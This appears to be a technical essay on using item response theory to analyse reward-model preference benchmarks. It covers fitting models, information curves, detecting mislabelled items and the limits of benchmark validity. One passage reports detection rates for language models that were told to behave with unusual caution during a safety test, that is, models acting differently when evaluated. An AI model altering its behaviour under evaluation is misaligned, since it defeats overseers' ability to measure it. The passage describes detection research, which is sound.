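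Accuracy is an adequate summary of a reward model's answers only if discrimination, a, is the same for every item. The Rasch model assumes this, and under it the number of right answers contains all the evidence about ability, regardless of which items they were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, proves this and concludes that anyone who reports an average benchmark score should first check that the Rasch model fits. Under the 2PL model, which lets a vary, the evidence is contained in the sum of a over the items that the test-taker got right.

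Suppose three items all have difficulty 0, with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. One reward model gets only the item with discrimination 2 right, and another gets only the item with discrimination 0.5 right. Both have an accuracy of one in three, but the most likely ability is 0.19 for the first model and −1.35 for the second.

Real items seem to differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared item response models with equal and varying discrimination on eight safety benchmarks that about 170 language models had taken. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted values of a differed by a factor of about ten. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, still favoured equal discrimination on seven of the eight. With so few test-takers, the data can show that discriminations differ without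 being sufficient to estimate each one precisely.

### Chance and ceilings

Under both formulas, P falls towards zero for very weak test-takers. But a reward model that assigns scores at random still gets half of all pairs right. The three-parameter (3PL) model therefore adds a lower asymptote c, a floor below which the curve doesn't fall:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

For a pair, c is normally 1/2. For an item with one good response and three bad ones, as in most of RewardBench 2, it is 1/4. At θ = b, the chance of a right answer is halfway between c and 1, so it is 75% for a pair and 62.5% for a four-way item, rather than 50%. The curve is still steepest at b.

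The floor can also lie below chance when test-takers systematically favor a wrong response, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a plain good response with an elaborate bad one, so they could well have this effect on reward models that score elaborate style higher.

Even the best reward models miss some items. The four-parameter (4PL) model allows for this with an upper asymptote d:

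P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

The parameter d is the chance that an arbitrarily able test-taker gives the answer in the key. In school tests, it accounts for careless slips by good students. In a preference benchmark, a low d can mean that the label is wrong, that neither response is clearly better, or that the item is too hard for even the most able models in the sample. The curve alone doesn't show which, so someone has to read the item.

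### Fitting the parameters

The data are a table with one row per reward model and one column per item. A cell contains 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fitting program searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table most probable. It maximises the likelihood

L = ∏ P_mi^(y_mi) · (1 − P_mi)^(1 − y_mi),

where the product runs over all cells, y_mi is the entry for reward model m on item i, and P_mi is the chance of a right answer under the model. Each cell contributes P if the answer was right and 1 − P if it was wrong.

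The difficulty is that nobody knows the abilities or the item parameters in advance. Nguyen and Zhang (2022), in *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory*, describe three standard ways to handle this for the Rasch model:

- Joint maximum likelihood estimates everything at once, usually by alternating between abilities and difficulties. With a fixed number of items, its difficulty estimates stay wrong however many test-takers join the sample.
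- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the abilities, often a normal one, and averages over it. It is fast and copes well with missing answers, but a wrong assumption about the distribution can distort the results.
- Conditional maximum likelihood uses the fact that the number of right answers contains all the evidence about ability. It compares only test-takers' patterns of answers given their totals, so the abilities drop out of the calculation. It needs no assumption about their distribution, but it becomes slow and numerically unstable with many items.

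Once the item parameters are known, estimating a new reward model's ability is much easier. Briggs covers three methods in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*. The first takes the θ that makes the answers most probable, but this estimate is infinite for a reward model that gets every item right. The other two combine the answers with a prior distribution of abilities and take either the peak or the mean of the resulting distribution, which keeps the estimate finite but pulls it towards the average.

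A preference benchmark may have thousands of items but perhaps only a hundred models, whereas a school test may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. Having so few models can make it hard to fit an IRT model with many parameters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the 4PL model never came out best on the eight benchmarks, and on several of them it reached a lower likelihood than the 3PL model. The 4PL model with d = 1 is the 3PL model, so a proper fit can't have a lower likelihood. The search for the best parameters had failed, with up to about 5,000 of them to estimate from about 170 rows. To fit the 4PL model to preference benchmarks, Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities with a simpler model, then held them fixed and fitted each item separately.

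#### Why the scale is a convention

If we add 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b, the differences θ − b stay the same, and so do the probabilities. The probabilities also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination a. These versions fit any data equally well, so researchers usually pick one by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

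A reward model with θ = 1 is one standard deviation above the average ability of the sample used for the fit. If the sample contains many broken reward models, a mediocre one can reach θ = 1. Comparing abilities from two separate fits requires a link between them, such as shared items. A model at θ = 2 is not twice as good as one at θ = 1, because the zero point is arbitrary.

#### One dimension and local independence

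All four formulas give each test-taker a single ability, which is a strong assumption for reward models. One model may be good at spotting errors in mathematics and poor at judging refusals, and another the reverse. A one-dimensional fit still returns a θ for both, but its meaning depends on how many mathematics and safety items the benchmark contains. Multidimensional models replace aθ with a sum such as a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, but have more parameters to estimate.

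An item shows differential item functioning when two groups of test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a reading passage on a topic that one group knows better. A preference item might show this effect if a language model wrote the good response and some of the reward models had been trained on that model's judgements.

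The other assumption, local independence, is that a test-taker's answers are unrelated once we know its ability and the item parameters. The likelihood above multiplies the probabilities of the cells, which is valid only under this assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a shared reading passage or prompt template as a typical cause of violations. RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt are at clear risk of violating it because they reuse only six responses. A reward model that badly overrates one bad response can lose three comparisons from that one mistake. An analysis that treats the three as separate evidence will overstate how precisely it has measured the model.

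### How much an item reveals

An item that every reward model gets right reveals nothing about which is better. Information makes this idea exact. Suppose we know an item's curve and see one answer y, which is 1 or 0. The logarithm of its likelihood is

y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P).

Its derivative with respect to θ shows how strongly the answer pulls the estimate of ability up or down:

P′ · (y − P) / [P(1 − P)],

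where P′ is the slope of the curve. The average pull at the true ability is zero. Information is the variance of the pull, and since y has variance P(1 − P), it comes to

I(θ) = P′² / [P(1 − P)].

Newsom (2025), in *Item Response Models*, gives this general formula, which works for any smooth curve. In the 2PL model the slope is P′ = aP(1 − P), so

I(θ) = a² · P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative about test-takers whose ability equals its difficulty. Its information at that point is a²/4. Doubling the discrimination quadruples this maximum but also narrows the range of abilities for which the item is useful.

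Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up. The sum over all items is the test information, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ).

For a reward model at θ = 1 and items with a = 1.5 and no guessing, an easy item at b = −2 gives P = σ(4.5) = 0.989 and information of 2.25 · 0.989 · 0.011, or about 0.024. An item at b = 1, where difficulty matches ability, gives P = 0.5 and information of 2.25 · 0.25, or about 0.56, which is about as much as 23 of the easy items. A standard error of 0.2 requires a test information of 25, so a benchmark would need 45 items at b = 1 or 1,023 at b = −2.

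#### The cost of guessing

With a chance floor, a right answer is weaker evidence because it may be luck. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, lists the information formulas for all four models. For the 3PL model, the formula is

I(θ) = a² · [(1 − P) / P] · [(P − c) / (1 − c)]².

At θ = b, a pair has c = 0.5 and P = 0.75, so its information is a² · (1/3) · (1/4) = a²/12. A four-way item has c = 0.25 and P = 0.625, so its information is a² · 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15a², 1.8 times that of the pair. An item without guessing would give 0.25a², three times that of the pair.

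The table extends the example with a = 1.5 and θ = 1 to other difficulties.

| Item difficulty b | Information without guessing | Four-way item (c = 0.25) | Pair (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

When guessing is impossible, an item two points above a model's ability is as informative as one two points below it. With pairs, where a model can guess, the harder item gives only about a tenth as much information as the easier one, because nearly all right answers to it are lucky. A benchmark builder who responds to high scores by adding extremely hard pairs will therefore gain little.

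The best pair for a given reward model is slightly easier than the model is able. By Tan's formula for the peak, the information from a pair is highest where θ exceeds b by 0.48/a, and there the reward model gets the pair right 81% of the time. For a four-way item, the corresponding figure is 68%. (Tan's own numerical examples show larger values of information for the same a, because Tan multiplies a by 1.7, an old convention that brings the logistic curve close to the normal one.)

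A four-way item gives 1.8 times as much information per prompt as a pair, but the reward model has to score four responses instead of two, so it gives slightly less information per response scored, 0.0375a² against 0.042a². Four-way items are still worth using when prompts and labels cost more than scoring, as they usually do, provided that adding bad responses leaves a unchanged. A four-way item can't be counted as three separate pairs to get more information, because all three would share the same good response and so wouldn't be locally independent.

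#### Precision depends on who takes the test

Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 pairs with a = 1.5 and b = −2. For a poor reward model at θ = −2, the test information is 94 and the standard error is 0.10. For a good one at θ = 1, the information is 6 and the standard error is 0.41. The benchmark would reliably identify a poor reward model, but a gap in ability of half a standard deviation between two good ones could easily be noise.

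A benchmark can have high overall reliability just by separating bad reward models from mediocre ones. Developers mostly choose among good ones, so test information at the top of the scale is more relevant to them than overall reliability.

The same calculation shows how precisely a set of reward models measures an item's difficulty. Because P depends on θ − b, an answer is as informative about difficulty as about ability. Consider a pair with a = 1, where a and c are known and every reward model's ability equals the item's difficulty. With 17 reward models, the number Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the standard error of b would be 0.84, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the abilities. With 114, it would be 0.32. Statements about individual items therefore need many more reward models than statements about a whole benchmark.

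### The Rasch and Bradley–Terry models

The Rasch model and the Bradley–Terry model both apply σ to the difference between two numbers. In the Rasch model, one number belongs to a test-taker and the other to an item. In the Bradley–Terry model, both belong to competitors of the same kind, such as two responses or two chess players.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give two ways to connect item response theory to the Bradley-Terry model. The more direct way is to treat an opponent as a test whose difficulty is the opponent's strength, so that beating the opponent counts as passing the test.

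The other way starts with two test-takers, i and j, who answer the same item. The chance that i is right and j is wrong is

e^(θᵢ − b) / [(1 + e^(θᵢ − b)) · (1 + e^(θⱼ − b))].

The chance of the opposite result has the same denominator, with e^(θⱼ − b) on top. Now suppose that exactly one of them got the item right. The chance that it was i is the first expression divided by the sum of both. The denominators cancel, and so does the factor e^(−b), which leaves

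e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which does not depend on item difficulty. If i has an ability of 2 and j an ability of 1, then i is right on 73% of the items that only one of them answers correctly, whether the items are easy or hard. The same formula can compare two items when a test-taker gets only one of them right, and the test-taker's ability cancels. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) uses this to estimate difficulties without estimating any abilities.

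Difficulty no longer cancels out once guessing is possible. With pairs (c = 0.5, a = 1) and the same abilities of 2 and 1, i wins 68% of the decisive items, those only one model gets right, at b = 1 but only 54% at b = 4. How often one reward model beats another on a pairwise benchmark therefore depends on how hard the pairs are.

The two models are also usually fitted to different kinds of data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that a global ranking requires comparisons that connect all the competitors, directly or through a chain of others. Reward models that answer the same benchmark items are always connected in this way. The preference data used to train a reward model usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects one prompt to another, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit would leave the scores for each prompt free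 to shift by a constant. Reward models can score responses to different prompts because one network computes all the scores, but the comparisons don't test whether those scores are on the same scale across prompts.

### Two ways to apply the theory to reward models

So far we have treated the reward model as the test-taker, but we can also treat it as the test, since it is meant to measure how good responses are.

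| Part of the theory | Reward model as test-taker | Reward model as measuring instrument |
|---|---|---|
| What has the trait θ | The reward model | The response |
| Meaning of θ | Skill at ranking labelled responses | Quality of the response |
| Items | Prompts with labelled responses | Separate judgements of the same response |
| Meaning of a high a | The item separates strong and weak reward models sharply | The judgement changes sharply with quality |

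#### The reward model as test-taker

Land and Bikel apply the theory in this way to preference benchmarks. From the fit, researchers can learn how precisely a benchmark measures good reward models, which items contribute almost nothing, which labels should be rechecked, and whether one ability is enough to explain the answers. This requires only the table of right and wrong answers.

The table cannot show whether θ is the ability that matters for training. Information measures how precisely θ is estimated, whatever ability θ represents. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark of coding problems copied from the web, whose results might fit the Rasch model perfectly while measuring how much a language model has memorised. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the off-policy reward models pose the same problem because their high benchmark scores did not carry over to PPO. Researchers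 can detect this problem only by comparing θ with an outcome outside the benchmark, such as the quality of the trained policy.

Still, item response theory makes that comparison more useful. If benchmark scores correlate weakly with policy quality among good reward models, researchers can use the test information at the top of the ability scale to check whether noise in the scores could explain the weak correlation.

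#### The reward model as measuring instrument

Policy training uses the reward model to measure the policy's responses rather than testing the reward model itself, so it is more direct to evaluate how precisely the reward model measures responses at different levels of quality. A reward model could separate terrible answers from decent ones very well but be unable to tell decent answers from excellent ones. In item response theory terms, it would have high information at low θ (here, response quality) and little at high θ.

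We need more than one judgement per response to separate the quality of the response from the error in its score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gets repeated judgements from a language-model judge by changing its prompt slightly, for instance with a typo, an extra line break or a paraphrase. It treats each version of the prompt as an item. The analysis uses the 2PL model for yes-or-no verdicts and an extension of it, the graded response model, for scores with several levels.

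Another extension, the many-facet Rasch model, adds a term for how strict each rater is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) mentions work in education that used it to check how severe and consistent language models are as graders. Severity doesn't affect a single reward model's comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount, but it causes problems if a developer mixes scores from several reward models.

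Repeated judgements can agree and still be wrong. If a reward model adds a point to every long answer, it will do so under every wording of the prompt, and the analysis will count the extra point as quality. Only an outside standard, such as careful human ratings of the same responses, can reveal this kind of bias.

The results also depend on which responses the reward model scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a common reliability coefficient based on how well yes-or-no items agree with each other. In one case, a judge's KR-20 was only 0.52, but a judge that made no errors would have received the same value because the coefficient mostly reflected the set of responses.

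The reliability of a reward model's scores depends on how much the responses vary in quality, as well as on the size of the model's errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the responses come from many different language models and their quality has a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If they all come from one policy and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26. The errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they account for about 74% of the variance in the scores.

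## What item response theory shows about preference benchmarks

Land and Bikel applied item response theory to seven benchmarks, mainly to find wrong labels. The test-takers were 114 language models from 2023 to 2026. Six of the models were dedicated reward models, and the other 108 were generative models that read the responses and chose the best one. Four of the benchmarks test preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH, are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The seven benchmarks contain 20,986 items, of which 14,610 are preference items (own count).

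### Finding wrong labels

Before fitting anything, the team removed 1,822 items. On 1,685 of them, 8% of the total, every generative model gave the same answer, so these items could not be used to distinguish between those models. The shared answer was usually correct, often on a clear-cut safety question. On the other 137, the most common answer was invalid or tied.

A four-parameter model for this many items has about 80,000 parameters, so the team fitted it in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items that models with higher scores on the rest of the subset tended to get right. At this stage they gave all items in a subset the same discrimination and set the floor at chance and the ceiling at 1. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted all four parameters separately for each of the 19,164 remaining items.

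If a label is wrong, the most able models should reject it, and the fitted ceiling d should be low. In practice d was a blunt indicator. It came out above 0.999 for 12,357 items, which leaves no way to rank them, and it was 0.73 for one RewardBench 2 item whose label was plainly wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With d = 0 the four-parameter formula becomes

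P = c · (1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

a curve that falls from c towards zero as ability rises. Their indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the best log-likelihood each version can reach, averaged over the models. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better: the abler the model, the less likely it is to agree with the label. This was the case for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted.

To check the flagged items, the team had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label. Excluding items it considered a matter of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabelled. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged items to be either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

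Simpler methods are nearly as precise as the new indicator. Ranking items by how many of the ten most able models reject the label gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Ranking them by how weakly they correlate with the rest of their subset gave 88%, and in the top 100 it matched the new indicator at 98%. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) also searches for flawed questions in response patterns, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes that method as a ranking by correlations between items and with the total score. Most of the signal comes from able models disagreeing with the label, and the forced-ceiling test adds a few points of precision.

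GPT-5.4 is an able language model, so a mistake it shares with other able models would count as a success for the indicator. Dropping GPT-5.4 from the 114 test-takers left the ranking of items almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. GPQA offers a partial check because experts wrote and validated its questions. The indicator flagged 6 of its 165 items. On these, weak models seem to guess while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a bad label. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as candidates for human review.

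The method also needs a large panel of models. Precision in the top 100 fell from 97% with 57 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

### Where the bad labels come from

Reading the flagged items by hand, Land and Bikel found three recurring sources of error:

- **Construction rules.** Many benchmarks label a response as good because it satisfies a rule, even if the other response is better. In RM-Bench, for example, a terse good response can face a detailed bad one, and the missing detail may matter more than the error planted in the bad response.
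- **Inherited mistakes.** Benchmark builders reuse older datasets, and errors in the original answer key carry over, sometimes into many variants of the same question.
- **No single best answer.** Some items have duplicate options, nearly equivalent responses or answers that depend on a convention.

The table gives totals for each benchmark, calculated from the published counts for its subsets.

| Benchmark | Items in the study | Removed before fitting | Flagged, as a share of fitted items |
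|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 20% | 4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 1% | 10% |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 12% | 7% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 3% | 9% |
| The three factual benchmarks | 6,376 | 1% | 0.5% |

RewardBench 2 has almost no items on which all generative models agree, but it has the highest share of suspect labels. The share is largest in precise instruction following, where 21% are flagged. A program labels these responses by checking one constraint, and capable models may prefer a response that breaks the constraint but serves the user better. Whether such a label is wrong depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

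In RM-Bench, 32% of the hard chat comparisons are flagged as suspect, but across all subjects only 8% of the hard comparisons are (own calculation). Suspect comparisons can therefore account for only a small part of the below-chance scores that some reward models get on the hard comparisons.

### How reward models differ from the other test-takers

Land and Bikel also estimated a separate ability for each model on each subset. The six reward models did better on preference items than their overall ability would predict, especially on RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the factual mathematics questions. Most of these differences were between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations of ability. A single θ therefore slightly understates how well reward models handle preference items.

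Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the preference labels detected as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. The paper gives two possible explanations. The model's training data, 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, may overlap with the benchmarks or their sources, or its developers may have tuned the data and the choice of model towards public benchmarks. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders cannot check for overlap.

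A model could also follow a benchmark's labelling rule without having seen its labels, as Land and Bikel acknowledge. For example, a reward model that favours plain answers would be more likely to agree with wrong labels in RM-Bench's hard comparisons. But only 262 of the 842 flagged preference items (own count) come from those comparisons, so this preference would explain at most part of the pattern.

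Suspect labels could substantially affect a leaderboard. If the Skywork model has the same 40-point advantage on the 10% of RewardBench 2 items with such labels, it gains about four points of overall accuracy (own calculation).

Test theory's person-fit statistics offer a more general way to detect odd answer patterns, by comparing a test-taker's answers with those expected at its estimated ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried one on language models that researchers had told to act with unusual caution during a safety test. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, the statistic caught at least 80% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour on only some items, but only 35% of those in which it did so on every item. The same check might reveal that a reward model had memorised a batch of hard items. It would probably miss contamination that raised performance evenly across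 the benchmark, since this would look like higher ability.

### What bad items do to accuracy and information

Suppose a share m of the pairs in a benchmark have flipped labels, and a reward model picks the truly better response with probability p on every pair. Its measured accuracy is then

(1 − m) · p + m · (1 − p) = p − m · (2p − 1).

When 7% of the labels are wrong (m = 7%), a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs scores 88.7%. If every model were equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled pairs, the wrong labels would compress the scores without changing their order. The order can change if some models agree with the wrong labels more often than others do. Suppose model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled pairs and model B on 93%, but A agrees with 10% of the wrong labels and B with 78%. A then scores 89% and B 92%, so B ranks higher even though A is more accurate.

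Flipped labels also make the total score less precise. The information in a total score is the squared slope of the expected score divided by the variance of the score. Flipping a label reverses the slope of that item's curve but leaves its variance, P(1 − P), unchanged, so the slopes partly cancel when the items are added up. If the items are otherwise alike, flipping a fraction m of the labels reduces the information to (1 − 2m)² of its original value (own derivation). This is 81% with 5% of labels flipped and 64% with 10% flipped. Deleting the flipped 10% would raise it to 90%, so removing mislabeled items can make a benchmark more precise even though it becomes shorter.

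An item that every reward model gets right is less harmful. Its curve is flat, so it provides no information, and it adds the same amount to every model's score. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. If a fifth of the items are like this, a five-point gap on the others becomes a four-point gap overall. The developer also pays to run these items.

### How to draw a test information curve for RewardBench 2

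Nobody appears to have published a test information curve for a reward model benchmark. The data for one are available, however. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects the individual answers of AI systems on 270 benchmarks, 92.1 million answers in all. Its entry for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 1,824 items and 188 subjects, the database's term for test-takers. An analyst could draw the curve as follows:

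1. Turn the scores into zeros and ones. About 2% are fractions, which record ties between responses. The analyst can treat these as missing, then check that counting them as wrong gives a similar curve.
2. Remove near-duplicate models, since ten versions of one reward model are not ten independent test-takers. Land and Bikel allowed no two models whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more.
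3. Set aside items with suspect labels, items that all models got right or all got wrong, and any items from the Ties domain, which have a different format.
4. Fit a three-parameter model with the floor c at 1/4.
5. Calculate every item's information at abilities from −3 to 3, add up the results at each ability, and plot the total along with the standard error, 1/√I(θ).
6. Mark on the curve the abilities of the reward models a developer might actually use.
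7. Repeat the fit on random resamples of the models to see how much the curve moves.

Step 4 needs the most care. An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination a, so overestimates of a make the benchmark look much more precise than it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured how large this error can be by fitting the same benchmark separately on two random halves of the models. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. With prior distributions that discourage extreme values, the figure was 68%. This means the items kept about 8% of their information without the priors and 46% with them (own calculation). Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ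 from human test data.

The finished curve can be checked using the area under each item's information curve, which is a · [1 + c · ln(c) / (1 − c)], or 0.54a for a four-way item and 0.31a for a pair (own derivation). An item's difficulty doesn't change this area, only where on the ability scale the information falls.

The next table illustrates this with two imaginary benchmarks, each with 1,824 four-way items and a = 1 for every item. Item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 in both, but their mean is 0 in the harder benchmark and −2 in the easier one. The table's values are not estimates for RewardBench 2.

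| Ability θ | Harder benchmark: information | Harder: standard error | Easier benchmark: information | Easier: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 77 | 0.11 | 218 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 157 | 0.08 | 210 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 218 | 0.07 | 147 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 210 | 0.07 | 79 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 147 | 0.08 | 35 | 0.17 |

Near θ = 2, the harder benchmark can distinguish two reward models at the usual 95% level if they differ by about 0.23, while the difference must be about 0.47 on the easier one. The harder benchmark is therefore better for choosing among the best reward models, even though both have the same number of items and the same total area under the curve.

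The closest published analysis in the database covers a different benchmark, *JudgeBench*. Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it reports a Rasch fit with 19 subjects and 350 items, but no information curve. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the fitted model gave the right one a higher chance of success 86% of the time on the data it was fitted to and 75% of the time on held-out data. This drop suggests overfitting, and 19 subjects are too few to measure the difficulty of individual items well.

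### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

A benchmark builder can also find informative items without fitting any curves. If two reward models prefer the same response in a pair, that pair can't show which model is better, so the builder can label only the pairs on which the models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*.

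They took 1,000 prompts, rewritten from existing benchmarks to reduce contamination, and had five language models answer each. Ten reward models scored all the responses. To make the scores comparable, the team rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models A and B, they then picked the ten response pairs with the largest value of

| [s_A(y) − s_A(y′)] − [s_B(y) − s_B(y′)] |,

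where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores. Ten reward models form 45 couples, so this gave 450 pairs to label instead of the 10,000 possible ones. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking of the reward models.

The selection appears to work as intended, since the ranking stayed nearly the same over five repetitions with new prompts and responses, while rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs varied much more. The labels also look sound, as Claude agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs.

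The ranking differs greatly from that of RewardBench 2. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first and agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does much better on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. It appears to be the same model, or a close variant of the one, that agreed with so many wrong labels in Land and Bikel's study. Both findings suggest that its benchmark score overstates its quality.

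Still, the method picks out extreme cases, so 24.9% is not an ordinary accuracy. The rescaling may also distort the comparison. If a reward model gives a few responses extreme scores, rescaling leaves its other scores close together. The method will then tend to select pairs whose rescaled scores are far apart for the opposing model but nearly equal for this one. Losing such a pair reveals little about how the model handles clear differences. Taste may also affect the results, since Luo and colleagues found that some reward models favoured short answers where Claude preferred fuller ones. They did not train any policies with the ten reward models, so we don't know which of the two rankings predicts policy quality better.

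### What ability adds to the raw score

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 language models each. Ranking the models by fitted ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by a plain average, the share of safe answers, with a Spearman correlation between 0.97 and 1.00 on every benchmark.

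Ability estimates may separate models better than scores do when the scores are near the ceiling. On a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart in ability.

This stretches the scale without making the measurement more precise. The test has 1,000 items, so a score of 0.999 means one unsafe answer and 0.957 means 43, a difference that is already clear from the raw scores. If every item had a = 1, the test information at a score of 0.999 could be at most 1,000 · 0.999 · 0.001, or about 1, which gives a standard error of at least 1 (own calculation). At 0.957 the standard error could be as low as 0.16. The abilities at the top are widely spread, but each depends on a handful of answers. The stretched scale would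 be more useful if the spread also predicted some outcome, which Spagliardi and colleagues did not test.

The method's clearer benefit is that it can require fewer items. An adaptive test picks each new item to be the most informative at the current estimate of ability. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. But on HarmBench a random selection did just as well, and on SafetyBench random items reached a correlation of 0.90 sooner than the adaptive test.

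In all these experiments, success means recovering the full benchmark's result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that matching this result with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Likewise, if a 50-item version of RewardBench 2 reproduced the full ranking perfectly, it would predict PPO results as badly as the full version does.

### Why precision is not validity

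Whether item response theory can make a preference benchmark predict policy quality comes down to a short argument:

1. The theory estimates ability from a table of right and wrong answers. Accuracy is a summary of the same table. A fit weights the answers differently but adds no new observations.
2. The benchmark's labels determine which answers are right.
3. The table contains no information about the policy that a developer will train, the responses it will write, or how good it will be afterwards.
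4. Two reward models with identical answers therefore get identical abilities, even if one would produce a good policy and the other a bad one.

A better estimate of a reward model's ability is still only an estimate of whatever the benchmark measures. *Validity*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives two conditions for a valid measurement: the trait must exist, and differences in the trait must cause the differences in the answers. Forecasting the quality of a policy trained with the reward model also requires that the trait matter for training.

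Some reward models scored high on RewardBench 2, but those scores did not carry over to PPO when the policy came from a different model family. Such a model might well work for a policy from its own family, but item response theory gives it only one ability value, θ, which can't match both outcomes.

We estimate that a more precise RewardBench 2 score would only slightly change its correlation with policy quality among the nine strong on-policy reward models. The benchmark's reliability in this group was about 0.95. By Spearman's attenuation formula, removing the remaining error would multiply the correlation by 1/√0.95, or about 1.03, changing it from the observed −0.33 to −0.34.

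Weighting the items differently could change the correlation more, but there is a limit to that as well. If ability and accuracy have a correlation of s, and accuracy and policy quality have one of r, the correlation between ability and policy quality must lie within

s · r ± √(1 − s²) · √(1 − r²).

With s = 0.97, the lowest value in the safety fits, and r = −0.33, the correlation could range from −0.55 to −0.09 (own calculation), so switching from accuracy to ability would not make it positive in this sample. The range would be wider if s were lower, as it may be among reward models of similar quality.

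#### Can the theory correct the labels?

The second premise seems open to an objection. Land and Bikel's method finds wrong labels, and correcting them changes what the benchmark measures and makes it more valid. But the method treats a label as wrong when the most able models' answers contradict it, and the other labels determine which models count as able.

Suppose most labels in a benchmark favour longer responses, regardless of quality. Reward models that score longer responses higher would then get the highest ability estimates. Where a label correctly favoured a short response, those models would disagree with it, and the method would flag the correct label as wrong. Item response theory can identify labels that conflict with the majority, but detecting a bias that the majority shares requires comparing the labels with an outside standard.

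#### Do more dimensions help?

A multidimensional model estimates several abilities for each reward model, one of which might predict policy quality better than the overall score. There is good evidence that single scores hide differences between abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and three factors explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so averaging the two scores would hide the trade-off. Ai2 built BenchMIRT, a tool that separates the abilities mixed together in a benchmark.

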